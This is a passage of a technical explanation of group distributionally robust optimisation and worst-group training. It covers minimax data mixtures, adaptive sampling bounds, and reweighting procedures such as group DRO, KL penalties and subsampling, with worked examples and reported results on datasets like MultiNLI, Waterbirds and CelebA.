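The right-hand side identifies the mixture to train on, which is the one where the lowest loss any model reaches is highest. In the quadratic example, the lowest loss with a share $w$ of B is $4w(1-w) + bw$. For $b = 2$ this peaks at $w = 0.75$ with a value of 2.25, as in the table. B-only training is the special case where the peak is at $w = 1$.

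Even with convex losses, training on the right mixture may not lead to the minimax solution. If the two losses are $t$ and $1 - t$, with $t$ between 0 and 1, the minimax solution is $t = 0.5$, and it minimizes the average loss only on the equal mixture. But the average loss on that mixture is 0.5 for every $t$, so training could also end at $t = 0$, where the worst-group loss is 1.

Something similar can happen with conditions that a language model can recognise from the input, such as prompt formats. A flexible network could do equally well on B while behaving in many different ways on A, and training only on B does not determine which. In that case, the sufficient condition has to hold for the particular model that training produced.

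The same game can be used to check how close a run is to the minimax loss. For any mixture, the lowest reachable average loss is a lower limit on the minimax loss, and the worst-group loss of any model is an upper limit. Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the difference between these limits, called the duality gap, to bound how far a model is from the minimax loss. With $b = 2$, the equal mixture has an average loss of 2 and a worst-group loss of 3, so the minimax loss lies between 2 and 3. With 75 per cent B, both losses are 2.25, so no model can have a lower worst-group loss. For a language model, the lower limit is only an estimate.

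Neural networks are not convex in their weights, and Sagawa and colleagues use a nonconvex example to show that reweighting the data can fail to produce the minimax solution. In their example, which has two data points and a one-parameter model, the minimax solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every weighting of the points leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

A simpler version with three models shows how this can happen. One model has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, another has 1 and 0, and a compromise model has 0.6 on both. On any mixture of the groups, the compromise model's average loss is 0.6, while the better of the other two has at most 0.5. Minimizing the average loss on a mixture therefore never selects the compromise model, although it has the lowest worst-group loss.

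It is less clear how much this matters for large networks. Słowik and Bottou proved that, under weak conditions, every local minimum of the worst-group objective is a stationary point for some mixture, meaning that the slope of the average loss there is zero. The point could still be a maximum of the average loss, but they think this is unlikely in very large networks, where the loss is nearly flat in most directions during training. They also note that the usual algorithms for the worst-group objective would miss such a point too. They conclude that, in practice, using those algorithms differs little from training on a well-chosen mixture.

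Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, give another reason to expect that a fixed mixture is often enough, based on the model's predictions instead of its weights. Cross-entropy is convex in the predicted probabilities, and a flexible enough model class contains the average of any two of its predictors. If the three models above output probabilities, averaging the predictions of the first two would give a loss of at most 0.5 on both groups, and the compromise model would no longer be the best. Thudi and Maddison prove that, over all bounded functions, a minimax solution again comes from a fixed mixture, the one with the highest Bayes error (the error that remains even for an ideal predictor).

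To find this mixture, their method fits a separate model to each group, combines the predictions, and adjusts the group weights to raise the combined loss. They tested it with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, on tables of census and face-attribute data with a moderate shift in labels. Worst-group accuracy improved by a relative 2.3% to 5.9% over training on balanced data. They also tested small transformers on synthetic sequences, but this is still very different from fine-tuning a language model.

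A good mixture may be hard to find even when one exists. Sagawa and colleagues point out that the right weights depend on the solution, so finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. Equal shares are only a guess at those weights. They tested equal shares on MultiNLI, a dataset where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They split the examples into six groups by label and by whether negation words were present. BERT, an early language model, had a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with equal sampling and 77.7% with group DRO. On two image datasets, equal sampling came within 3 to 6 points of group DRO. Some other fixed mixture might have done better on MultiNLI, but they did not search for one.

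Guarantees for non-convex models remain limited. *Robust Learning of A Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an efficient algorithm whose worst-group loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, but the proof covers only a model with a single neuron.

### How adaptive sampling saves data

So far, the developer has only had to decide how to weight examples that were readily available. When collecting examples takes substantial money or effort, the developer also has to decide how many to collect from each group. Learning theorists call this problem multi-distribution learning. The aim is to find a predictor whose worst-group error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, using as few examples as possible.

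The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the class of models is. A common measure of flexibility is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Learning one group takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A developer who fixes equal budgets for $m$ groups in advance needs about $m$ times as many.

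*On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) showed that adaptive sampling can replace this multiplication with an addition. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws one example from the weighted mixture to improve the predictor. Once every $m$ steps it also draws one example from each group, to estimate which groups have high loss and raise their weights. The groups share the examples used for learning, and each additional group adds only the examples needed to check it, about $1/\varepsilon^2$.

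Their bound covered finite classes of models. Whether it extended to every class of VC dimension $d$ was an open problem in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023). Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, proved that it does, with a total of about

$$\frac{d + m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) contains a nearly identical bound from the same time. With $d = 1{,}000$, 20 groups and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, equal fixed budgets would require about 8 million examples and adaptive sampling about 408,000. Nobody should use these formulas to budget for a language model, whose VC dimension is enormous, but the comparison explains why it helps to choose the groups during training.

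To achieve this saving, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues returns a collection of predictors and picks one at random for each input. They proved that finding a single predictor from the original class can take about $dm/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which cancels the saving. For convex losses, averaging the parameters gives a single predictor and avoids this problem. A developer who wants one fine-tuned network can't rely on either the guarantee for random selection or the one for convex losses.

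Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao also tried adaptive sampling on neural networks, drawing more examples from groups with high loss. With standard settings, adaptive sampling gave BERT a worst-group accuracy of 70.3% on MultiNLI, compared with 66.6% for group DRO. When they stopped training early, accuracy fell to 43.1% with adaptive sampling but rose to 77.7% with group DRO. Adaptive sampling was better in every setting on the two image datasets, but the language results give little reason to prefer it.

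### Collecting hard examples is different from training only on them

The strongest theoretical support for concentrating on the hardest group comes from Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*. They consider groups of very different difficulty, where the learner does not know in advance which are hard. Suppose that 89 of 100 groups need 100 examples each, ten need 1,000, and one needs 10,000. The learner can proceed in three rounds:

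1. Draw 100 examples from every group, which is enough to learn 89 of them. This costs 10,000 examples.
2. Draw 1,000 from each of the remaining 11, which leaves one group unlearned. This costs 11,000.
3. Draw 10,000 from the last group.

The total is 31,000 examples. A learner with only one round would have to draw 10,000 from every group, or a million in all, and a learner with two rounds would need at least 110,000. Two or three rounds of measuring and collecting can therefore give most of the benefit of adaptive sampling, at least when a perfect predictor exists, as it does here.

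The last round collects data only from the hardest group, but the learner keeps what it learned about the other 99. In this construction, each group depends on a separate part of the problem, so new data about one group cannot worsen predictions for another. Fine-tuning, however, changes weights that all conditions share, so training on one condition can worsen performance on others. A developer could therefore collect all of the last round's new data from the worst condition and still include the earlier examples in training.

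Nguyen and colleagues describe another situation in which most examples should come from a few groups. They assume that for every possible model, a set of at most $\beta$ groups has losses that exceed all the others by a clear margin. Their algorithm first samples from every group, then draws only from the groups currently in this set, so the main term in the number of examples it needs grows with $\beta$ instead of with the total number of groups. The set can change as the model changes. If it always contains exactly one group and the losses vary continuously, that group must be the same for every model, because a different group could become the worst only after a tie, which the margin rules out. If that group is B, training on B alone is a minimax choice. This condition is very strict because it must hold even for models that are excellent on B and terrible elsewhere.

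Checking a classifier on a group can also take more examples than learning the group. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) studies groups that share one ideal classifier and whose labels are wrong at a limited rate. With constant noise, learning one group takes about $d/\varepsilon$ examples, but checking a given classifier directly takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$. For $d = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 5,000 examples to learn a group and 10,000 to check it, so learning every group separately takes fewer examples. For more flexible models, with larger $d$, sharing data across groups takes fewer.

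Their shared algorithm trains on an equal mixture of the groups it has not yet learned, tests the result on each, and removes the groups that pass. Each round removes at least half of the remaining groups. The algorithm can safely drop the easy groups because it stores a separate classifier for each group. A developer could imitate this with a separate LoRA correction for each condition, if the system can recognise the condition when a user sends a prompt.

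## Training procedures, from picking one condition to reweighting them all

Once developers have measured every condition, they can train on the worst one alone, train on all of them with extra weight on the worst, or do something in between. Each procedure sets weights $q_g$ that sum to 1 and lowers the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, where $L_g$ is the loss on condition $g$. The procedures differ in how unequal the weights become and how often they change. They all use condition labels during training, but the finished model doesn't need them.

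### Picking the worst condition

In the simplest procedure, the developer scores the model on every condition and fine-tunes it only on data from the one with the lowest score. This takes one round of evaluation and one ordinary training run, and the main setting is the length of that run. The procedure makes sense if a pilot suggests that the condition will stay the worst, or that training on it also improves the others. It has no way to correct for another condition getting worse during the run.

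A developer can also choose the worst condition repeatedly, by computing the loss on every condition, training only on the one with the highest loss, and then computing the losses again. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives these steps as a rough summary of group DRO, although the real algorithm is more gradual. The main setting is how long to train before each new evaluation. With six conditions of 500 questions each, every evaluation requires generating and scoring another 3,000 answers.

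Training only on the group with the higher loss at each step can make the parameter oscillate. In the earlier quadratic example with $b = 0$, the losses are $A(t) = (t-1)^2$ and $B(t) = (t+1)^2$, and the best compromise is $t = 0$, where both losses are 1. The table shows what happens when this procedure starts from $t = 0.2$ with a learning rate of 0.25.

| Step | $t$ | Loss on A | Loss on B | Group trained next |
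|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.44 | B |
| 1 | −0.40 | 1.96 | 0.36 | A |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 1.69 | B |
| 3 | −0.35 | 1.82 | 0.42 | A |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.76 | B |

Each step lowers the loss it trains on, but $t$ ends up alternating between $1/3$ and $-1/3$. The larger of the two losses is then always 1.78, which is higher than at the start. Training on both groups equally would halve $t$ at every step, so it would approach the compromise at $t = 0$.

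A smaller learning rate reduces the swings. At a rate of 0.05, the larger loss settles at about 1.11, and a rate that decays towards zero removes the oscillation in this example. Longer rounds make the swings larger. If each round trains on one group until its loss stops falling, $t$ jumps between −1 and 1, and the other group has a loss of 4 after each round.

With a real model, noise in the loss estimates adds to the problem. The worst source changed often in Zang and colleagues' training runs, so a hard switch would have replaced all the training data each time. Oren and colleagues' earlier algorithm also picked the groups with the worst average loss at each iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable under some settings, and it had no convergence guarantee, so they changed the weights gradually instead.

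### Averaging the worst few

A milder change is to train on the $k$ groups with the highest losses, in equal shares. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) treats this as a generalisation of group DRO. Setting $k = 1$ selects only the worst group, and setting $k$ to the number of groups gives the uniform mixture.

Averaging the loss over the $k$ worst conditions is useful when you can't tell from the test data which of the weakest two or three is the worst. Conditions still move in and out of the top $k$, but each swap replaces only $1/k$ of the training data. However, the average can fall while the worst loss rises. With $k = 2$, a model with losses of 1.2 and 0.6 on its two worst conditions has a lower average than a model with 1.0 on both.

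### Group DRO, line by line

Group DRO has two step sizes: $\eta_\theta$, the ordinary learning rate for the model, and $\eta_q$, which controls how fast the group weights change. With $m$ groups, the algorithm is:

1. Start from the pretrained model and give every group the weight $q_g = 1/m$.
2. Draw one group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups.
3. Draw an example $(x, y)$ from that group and compute its loss $\ell$.
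4. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$.
5. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
6. Update the model: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \nabla \ell$.
7. Return to line 2.

The weight update is easier to follow when the losses of all groups are available at once. Take three groups with equal weights, losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, and $\eta_q = 1$. The new weights are

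$$\frac{(e^{0.2},\; e^{0.5},\; e^{1.1})}{e^{0.2} + e^{0.5} + e^{1.1}} \approx (0.21,\; 0.28,\; 0.51)$$

The hardest group now has about half the weight, and the easiest still has a fifth.

The published version uses only one group per step. If it draws the third group, the weights become 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. If it draws the first, they become 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31, so even the easiest group gains weight when drawn. A loss is never negative, so drawing a group never lowers its weight. The method works because it draws all groups about equally often, and a group with a higher loss gains more weight from each draw.

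Line 6 also shrinks the model's steps. Averaged over the draws, a step is $1/m$ as large as one that uses all the groups at once. A developer who switches from ordinary training to group DRO and keeps the same learning rate may therefore undertrain the model. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the loss by the number of groups to avoid this.

Another option is to draw groups in proportion to their weights and leave the gradient unscaled, as *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) does in its robust training experiments. Low-weight groups then supply few loss measurements, so the weight update has to divide each measurement by the chance of drawing that group. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) adds a small constant to the divisor so that a rare draw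 doesn't cause a huge jump in the weights.

Group DRO needs little more memory or time than ordinary training. It stores one extra number per group, and Sagawa and colleagues measured a run-time difference of less than 5%.

### The convergence guarantee

Sagawa and colleagues also proved that the algorithm approaches the minimax loss when the loss is convex. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the gap between the worst-group loss of the average model over $T$ steps and the lowest possible worst-group loss. Then

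$$\text{average of } \varepsilon_T \;\le\; \frac{2m}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sqrt{10\,R^2 S^2 + 10\,M^2 \ln m}$$

The average is over the random draws. The constants are upper limits on the size of the model's parameters ($R$), the slope of the loss ($S$) and the loss itself ($M$). Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. Doubling the number of groups slightly more than doubles the bound, so keeping the bound the same takes more than four times as many steps. The theoretical work from 2022 obtained a better rate by drawing groups according to their current weights.

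The guarantee does not cover fine-tuning a language model, because the loss is not convex. It also applies only to the average of the parameters over the whole run, but developers normally keep the parameters from one point in training. Sagawa and colleagues relied on experiments to show that the algorithm behaves well on neural networks.

### What the step size does

The table shows the weights after one full-information update from equal weights, with the same three losses as before.

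| Step size $\eta_q$ | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With a step size of zero, training uses the uniform mixture, and with a very large one it uses only the worst group. In the two-group example, full-information updates with $\eta_q = 0.1$ bring $t$ from 0.2 to 0.01 in two steps. $t$ then overshoots to about −0.04 and comes back. After 15 steps, the larger loss is 1.01. With $\eta_q = 5$, the oscillation returns and the larger loss stays near 1.7.

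The weights also depend on how long training runs, because the updates accumulate. If the losses stay the same, ten updates with a step size of 0.1 have the same effect as one with a step size of 1. With a step size of 0.001, the group with a loss of 1.1 needs about 3,800 full updates to reach ten times the weight of the group with a loss of 0.5. If each step draws only one of the three groups, this takes about 11,500 steps. A short fine-tuning run could therefore end with nearly uniform weights, and the developer might wrongly conclude that reweighting does not help.

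In a long run, by contrast, a group whose loss always stays highest can eventually take nearly all the weight, even if its loss is only slightly higher than the others' and the model has nothing left to learn from it. Bartelds and colleagues saw this when fine-tuning speech recognition models on several languages. Their loss grows with the length of a recording, and the Spanish recordings were long, so group DRO gave Spanish a large weight although it was among the languages the models recognised best.

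Their method, CTC-DRO, computes the losses on batches with about the same total length of audio and changes the weight update to

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\!\big(\eta_q L_g/(q_g + \alpha)\big)}{\sum_h q_h \exp\!\big(\eta_q L_h/(q_h + \alpha)\big)}$$

In CTC-DRO, the larger a group's weight is, the less its loss adds to that weight. With fixed losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, $\alpha = 0.1$ and small updates, the weights settle at 0.04, 0.26 and 0.69, while under standard group DRO they keep moving towards 0, 0 and 1. CTC-DRO lowered the error rate on the worst language in all five sets of languages, by up to 47.1%, and the average error rate by up to 32.9%. The group DRO runs formed batches differently, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of the new update.

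### Penalising unequal weights

Another way to prevent one group from taking over is to subtract a penalty when the weights move away from equal shares. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best weights for given losses are

$$q_g = \frac{e^{L_g/\lambda}}{\sum_h e^{L_h/\lambda}}$$

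These weights depend only on the current losses, so a group whose loss stays slightly higher than the others' does not keep gaining weight over time. A large $\lambda$ gives nearly equal weights, and $\lambda = 0$ puts all the weight on the worst group.

Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*, compared several penalties, including zero, when pretraining a speech model to predict symbols for masked stretches of audio. A codebook, which is a random table of sound patterns, determines the correct symbols. Each of four codebooks, applied to the same recordings, defined one group. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model separately on five languages and measured the word error rate, where lower is better.

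| Codebook weights in pretraining | Average word error rate | Portuguese, the worst language |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8.9% | 18.9% |
| Worst codebook only ($\lambda = 0$) | 9.1% | 20.0% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 8.6% | 18.5% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 8.6% | 18.4% |

Always training on the current worst codebook did slightly worse than equal weights, and every version with a penalty did better. With a hard switch, a small difference in loss can determine which codebook gets all the weight. In one example from the $\lambda = 0$ run, a codebook with a loss of 3.35 received all the weight, while the next, at 3.31, received none.

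Example weights from a run with a penalty were 0.23, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.28, which match the formula for $\lambda = 1$. It is a little surprising that weights so close to equal would lower the error rate by half a point. The paper gives one score per setting, so some of the gain may be variation between runs. The groups were codebooks, not languages, so the result shows how useful the pretraining was, not whether the worst group improved.

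The strength of the penalty also has to be tuned, usually by training a model for each candidate value. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, instead adjust it during training, using the worst-group loss on validation data. They also have a version for data with few group labels that learns to predict the missing labels.

### Group DRO in language model fine-tuning

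In *STaR-DRO*, one of the more direct tests on language models, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models to label messages between patients and clinicians with nine codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision. The training data contained only 1,268 sentences, and some codes were rare. The table gives the F1 score for the codes. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels the model finds.

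| Llama model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| 3B | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| 8B | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| 70B | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

Standard group DRO lowered the three smaller models' scores by about two points and raised the largest model's score by almost one. The score pools all the codes, so a decline does not mean that the worst code got worse. STaR-DRO's average validation loss across groups was 21.3% lower than ordinary fine-tuning's and 14.8% lower than group DRO's. This implies that group DRO's loss was roughly 8% lower than ordinary fine-tuning's, even though its labels were less accurate on three of the four models.

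Fodeh and colleagues blame noisy weight updates. Each GPU processed three examples at a time, so each batch was missing most of the nine groups. STaR-DRO smooths each group's loss over many batches and can set an easy group's weight to exactly zero. It then converts the weights into multipliers for the training loss. Groups whose weight is at or below an equal share keep a multiplier of 1, while harder groups get larger multipliers, up to a limit of between 10 and 30. Both robust methods start reweighting only in the second of three passes through the data.

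If three groups had weights of 0.21, 0.28 and 0.51, a limit of 10 would give them multipliers of 1, 1 and about 4.3. The paper describes this as emphasising hard groups without suppressing easy ones, which is only partly true because the training loss is a weighted average. With equal numbers of examples, the two easier groups would each fall from 33% to 16% of the total, although the limit guarantees that they never disappear.

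Researchers have also adapted group DRO to preference training and to other kinds of model. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies it to groups of problems sorted by difficulty. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses it to adapt models for data tables, estimating the groups from the data instead of taking them from known labels.

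### Blending the worst-group loss with the average

A developer can also keep the average loss in the objective and add the worst-group loss in a fixed proportion:

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{average}} + \lambda \max_g L_g$$

$\lambda$ is the share given to the worst group, so 0 means ordinary training and 1 means the pure worst-group objective. In the quadratic example with $b = 2$, the worst loss is 3 at $\lambda = 0$ and 2.56 at $\lambda = 0.25$. It falls to the minimax value of 2.25 at $\lambda = 0.5$, and larger values of $\lambda$ give the same solution. More generally, for any $\lambda$ above zero, the model that minimises the blend cannot have a higher worst-group training loss than the model that minimises the average. If it did, the average-minimising model would be at least as good on the average and better on the worst group, so it would have a lower blended loss.

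In *SFT-GO*, Kim, Thakur and colleagues (2025) applied this blend to groups of tokens. They split each example's tokens into important and unimportant groups, then added the higher of the two groups' losses to the ordinary loss, with $\lambda = 0.9$. Their methods for splitting the tokens included using word rarity and using LLMLingua-2, a model that predicts which words a shortened prompt should keep.

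With LLMLingua-2 and LIMA (a set of about 1,000 instruction examples), the average benchmark score rose from 40.6 to 42.0 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 45.1 to 47.3 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Much of the larger model's gain came from HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, where its score rose from 57.1 to 64.0. With five examples in the prompt, its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell slightly, from 63.5 to 62.7.

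Letting $\lambda$ decay during training helped the smaller model a little (42.0 versus 41.6 with a constant value) and hurt the larger one (46.8 versus 47.3). The choice of token groups also mattered. When Kim and colleagues grouped tokens by word rarity, the loss on important tokens soon fell below the loss on the others, so the maximum selected the unimportant tokens and training became much like ordinary fine-tuning. The study shows that a blend can improve average scores, but it did not test robustness to different conditions, because every example contains both groups of tokens.

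### Setting the trade-off by hand

Some developers may want to protect one group more than the others. *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (Phan, Wilson and Lei, 2024) lets the developer set a number $c_g$ for each group and steers training towards equal values of $c_g L_g$. Doubling $c_g$ halves the target loss for that group relative to the others. At each step, the method combines the groups' gradients so that the update does not raise the currently largest loss and limits any increase in the other groups' losses.

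One test used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and the model had to recognise blond hair. With all the numbers equal, accuracy on the smallest group was 91.7% after one pass through the data. Doubling that group's number raised its accuracy to 95.6%, but another group's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 91.1%, making it the new worst group. Each choice of numbers needs its own training run. To limit the computation, the method freezes the main model and trains only a small set of added inputs, with about 0.4% as many parameters as the full image model it was compared with.

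### Fixed weights and smaller samples

Static upweighting sets the group weights before training and keeps them fixed. It commonly weights each group by the inverse of its size or draws every group equally often, which gives the uniform mixture. Subsampling reaches the same balance by discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest. Both methods are easy to implement, and their weights cannot oscillate because they don't depend on the losses.

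Equal sampling and subsampling both have drawbacks when one group is tiny. In MultiNLI, where equal sampling did worse than ordinary training, the smallest of the six groups has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Sampling the groups equally for 206,175 draws would repeat each example in that group about 23 times, which makes memorisation more likely, though regularisation can reduce it. Subsampling every group to 1,521 examples avoids the repetition but would keep only 9,126 examples, or 4.4% of the data.

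That loss of data may matter less for a model that learned the necessary skills in pretraining. In results that Phan and colleagues collected for pretrained image models, worst-group accuracy on a bird-recognition dataset was 86.9% with subsampling, 88.0% with upweighting and 86.7% with group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 86.1%, 83.3% and 86.3%, respectively.

Fixed weights can also beat weights based on the loss. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) divides training tokens into payload and boilerplate and compares ways of weighting them. On one dataset, giving both groups equal total weight scored 0.950, while a rule based on their losses scored 0.905, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Suppressing the boilerplate almost entirely scored highest, at 0.970. But this score measures only how well the model learned the new material, and the paper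 warns against judging the methods without also considering its second measure.

### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Group labels needed | Main setting | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the worst condition once | For the test data and the chosen condition | Length of the run | Another condition becomes the worst |
| Pick again every round | For all data | Length of a round | Performance swings between groups |
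| Average the worst few | For all data | Number of groups, $k$ | The average improves but the worst group does not |
| Group DRO | For all training data, known or estimated | Weight step size, $\eta_q$ | A noisy group takes nearly all the weight |
| Group DRO with a penalty | For all training data, known or estimated | Strength of the penalty | A strong penalty leaves the mixture almost uniform |
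| Blend of worst-group and average loss | For all training data | Share of the worst-group loss, $\lambda$ | A small share changes little, and a large one can oscillate |
| Static upweighting | For all training data | The fixed weights | The model memorises a small group |
| Subsampling | For all training data | Examples kept per group | Too little data remains |

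## Why models overfit the worst group, and what prevents it

Group DRO and the other adaptive methods respond to training losses. A large network can push those losses close to zero in every group by memorising the examples, and reweighting then has almost no effect. The model may still fail on new inputs from a small group, because it has memorised a few dozen examples without learning a rule that covers the rest.

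### When every training loss is near zero

Write $\hat L_g$ for the loss on a group's training examples and $L_g$ for the loss on new inputs from the same group. The difference between them is the generalisation gap $\delta_g$:

$$L_g(\theta) = \hat L_g(\theta) + \delta_g(\theta)$$

If every $\hat L_g$ is nearly zero, so are their average and their maximum, and the same model is close to optimal for both objectives. The gradients are also nearly zero, so multiplying one group's gradient by ten changes little. The loss on new data is then almost entirely $\delta_g$, which tends to be largest for the smallest groups.

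Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this on three datasets, each with a shortcut that works for most training examples and fails for a small group:

- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background matches the bird 95% of the time. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
- In CelebA, most of the blond people are women, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
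- In MultiNLI, negation words usually signal a contradiction. In the smallest group, with 1,521 examples, the second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first.

They fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, on the two image datasets and BERT on MultiNLI. These models are old and small by current standards, but nobody has documented the problem as clearly on newer ones. The long runs lasted 300 epochs (passes through the data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. The short runs lasted one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

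| Dataset | Average training, long | Group DRO, long | Average training, short | Group DRO, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

After the long runs, every model got at least 99% of its worst group's training examples right. On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO did no better than average training, as the argument predicts. Sagawa and colleagues report the same result for all three datasets, but on Waterbirds group DRO was still 17 points ahead. Presumably the group weights had already influenced which solution the network reached by the time its losses fell to near zero.

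Early stopping helped only when combined with group DRO. With average training, it made worst-group accuracy much lower on both image datasets. A model stopped before it can fit every example leaves some unfitted, and under the average objective these are mostly the rare ones, because they add least to the average loss. On Waterbirds, the short average run classified only 7.1% of the worst group's *training* images correctly, against 74.2% for group DRO. The short group DRO runs lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

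### Weight penalties and the size adjustment

Another way to prevent memorisation is to add a penalty $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which keeps the weights small. Sagawa and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy then reached 84.6% and 86.7% with group DRO, but fell to 21.3% and 37.8% with average training. For BERT they tried seven values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 10, and none did better than no penalty. Of early stopping and the penalty, only early stopping therefore worked on their one language task.

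Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise less well. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a rough estimate of the gap to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left( \hat L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right)$$

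The best value on Waterbirds was $C = 2$. This adds $2/\sqrt{56} \approx 0.27$ to the loss of the group with 56 images and 0.03 to that of the largest group, which has 3,498. In training, the small group therefore counts as the worse one until its loss is about 0.23 below the large group's. The same term would have no effect in average training, because it would only add a constant to the total.

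The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps were more even, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. Setting $C = 4$ was too large for Waterbirds, where it improved performance on the small groups but worsened it on the large ones.

These results depended on unusually good validation data. The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set. Someone with only 56 examples would have to hold some out of training to tune $C$, and the resulting scores would be very noisy.

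But the groups used in training did not have to be exactly right. In another CelebA run, Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the model was trained with those groups and 37.8% when it was trained on the average loss.

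Leaving a group out altogether is riskier. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved that there is at least one group whose omission can make group DRO produce a model that does worse on that group than ordinary training would, unless ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups.

### Repeating rare examples

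Memorisation may also be why equal sampling of the groups did so badly on MultiNLI. In three epochs, the model would see each example of the smallest group about 70 times. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that fitting the rare group made the model worse on the others. Equal sampling scored 1.6 points below ordinary training, which is within the margin of error, so it is safer to conclude only that it didn't help. It also scored 13 points below group DRO, a gap far too large to be noise.

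LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tracked the decline over time in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. They balanced classes instead of groups, for example by giving blond and non-blond faces equal weight. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended no higher than without balancing. CelebA has 5.7 times as many non-blond faces as blond ones, so balancing shows the model each blond man 5.7 times as often as each non-blond person. Well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse.

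Discarding examples from the larger class avoids the repetition. This worked better on CelebA but hurt performance on Waterbirds. Landbirds are the larger class in Waterbirds, but only 184 of them appear on water, and cutting the class to the size of the smaller one leaves about 56 of these.

LaBonte and colleagues also tried discarding part of the larger class and oversampling the smaller one to correct the remaining imbalance. This compromise beat all the simpler forms of balancing on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA, it reduced the collapse but did not beat discarding alone.

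### Chasing mislabelled examples

Wrong labels worsen overfitting, especially for methods that target individual high-loss examples instead of groups. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), for example, minimises the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong and those examples have the highest losses, they make up a tenth of what CVaR trains on when $\alpha = 0.1$.

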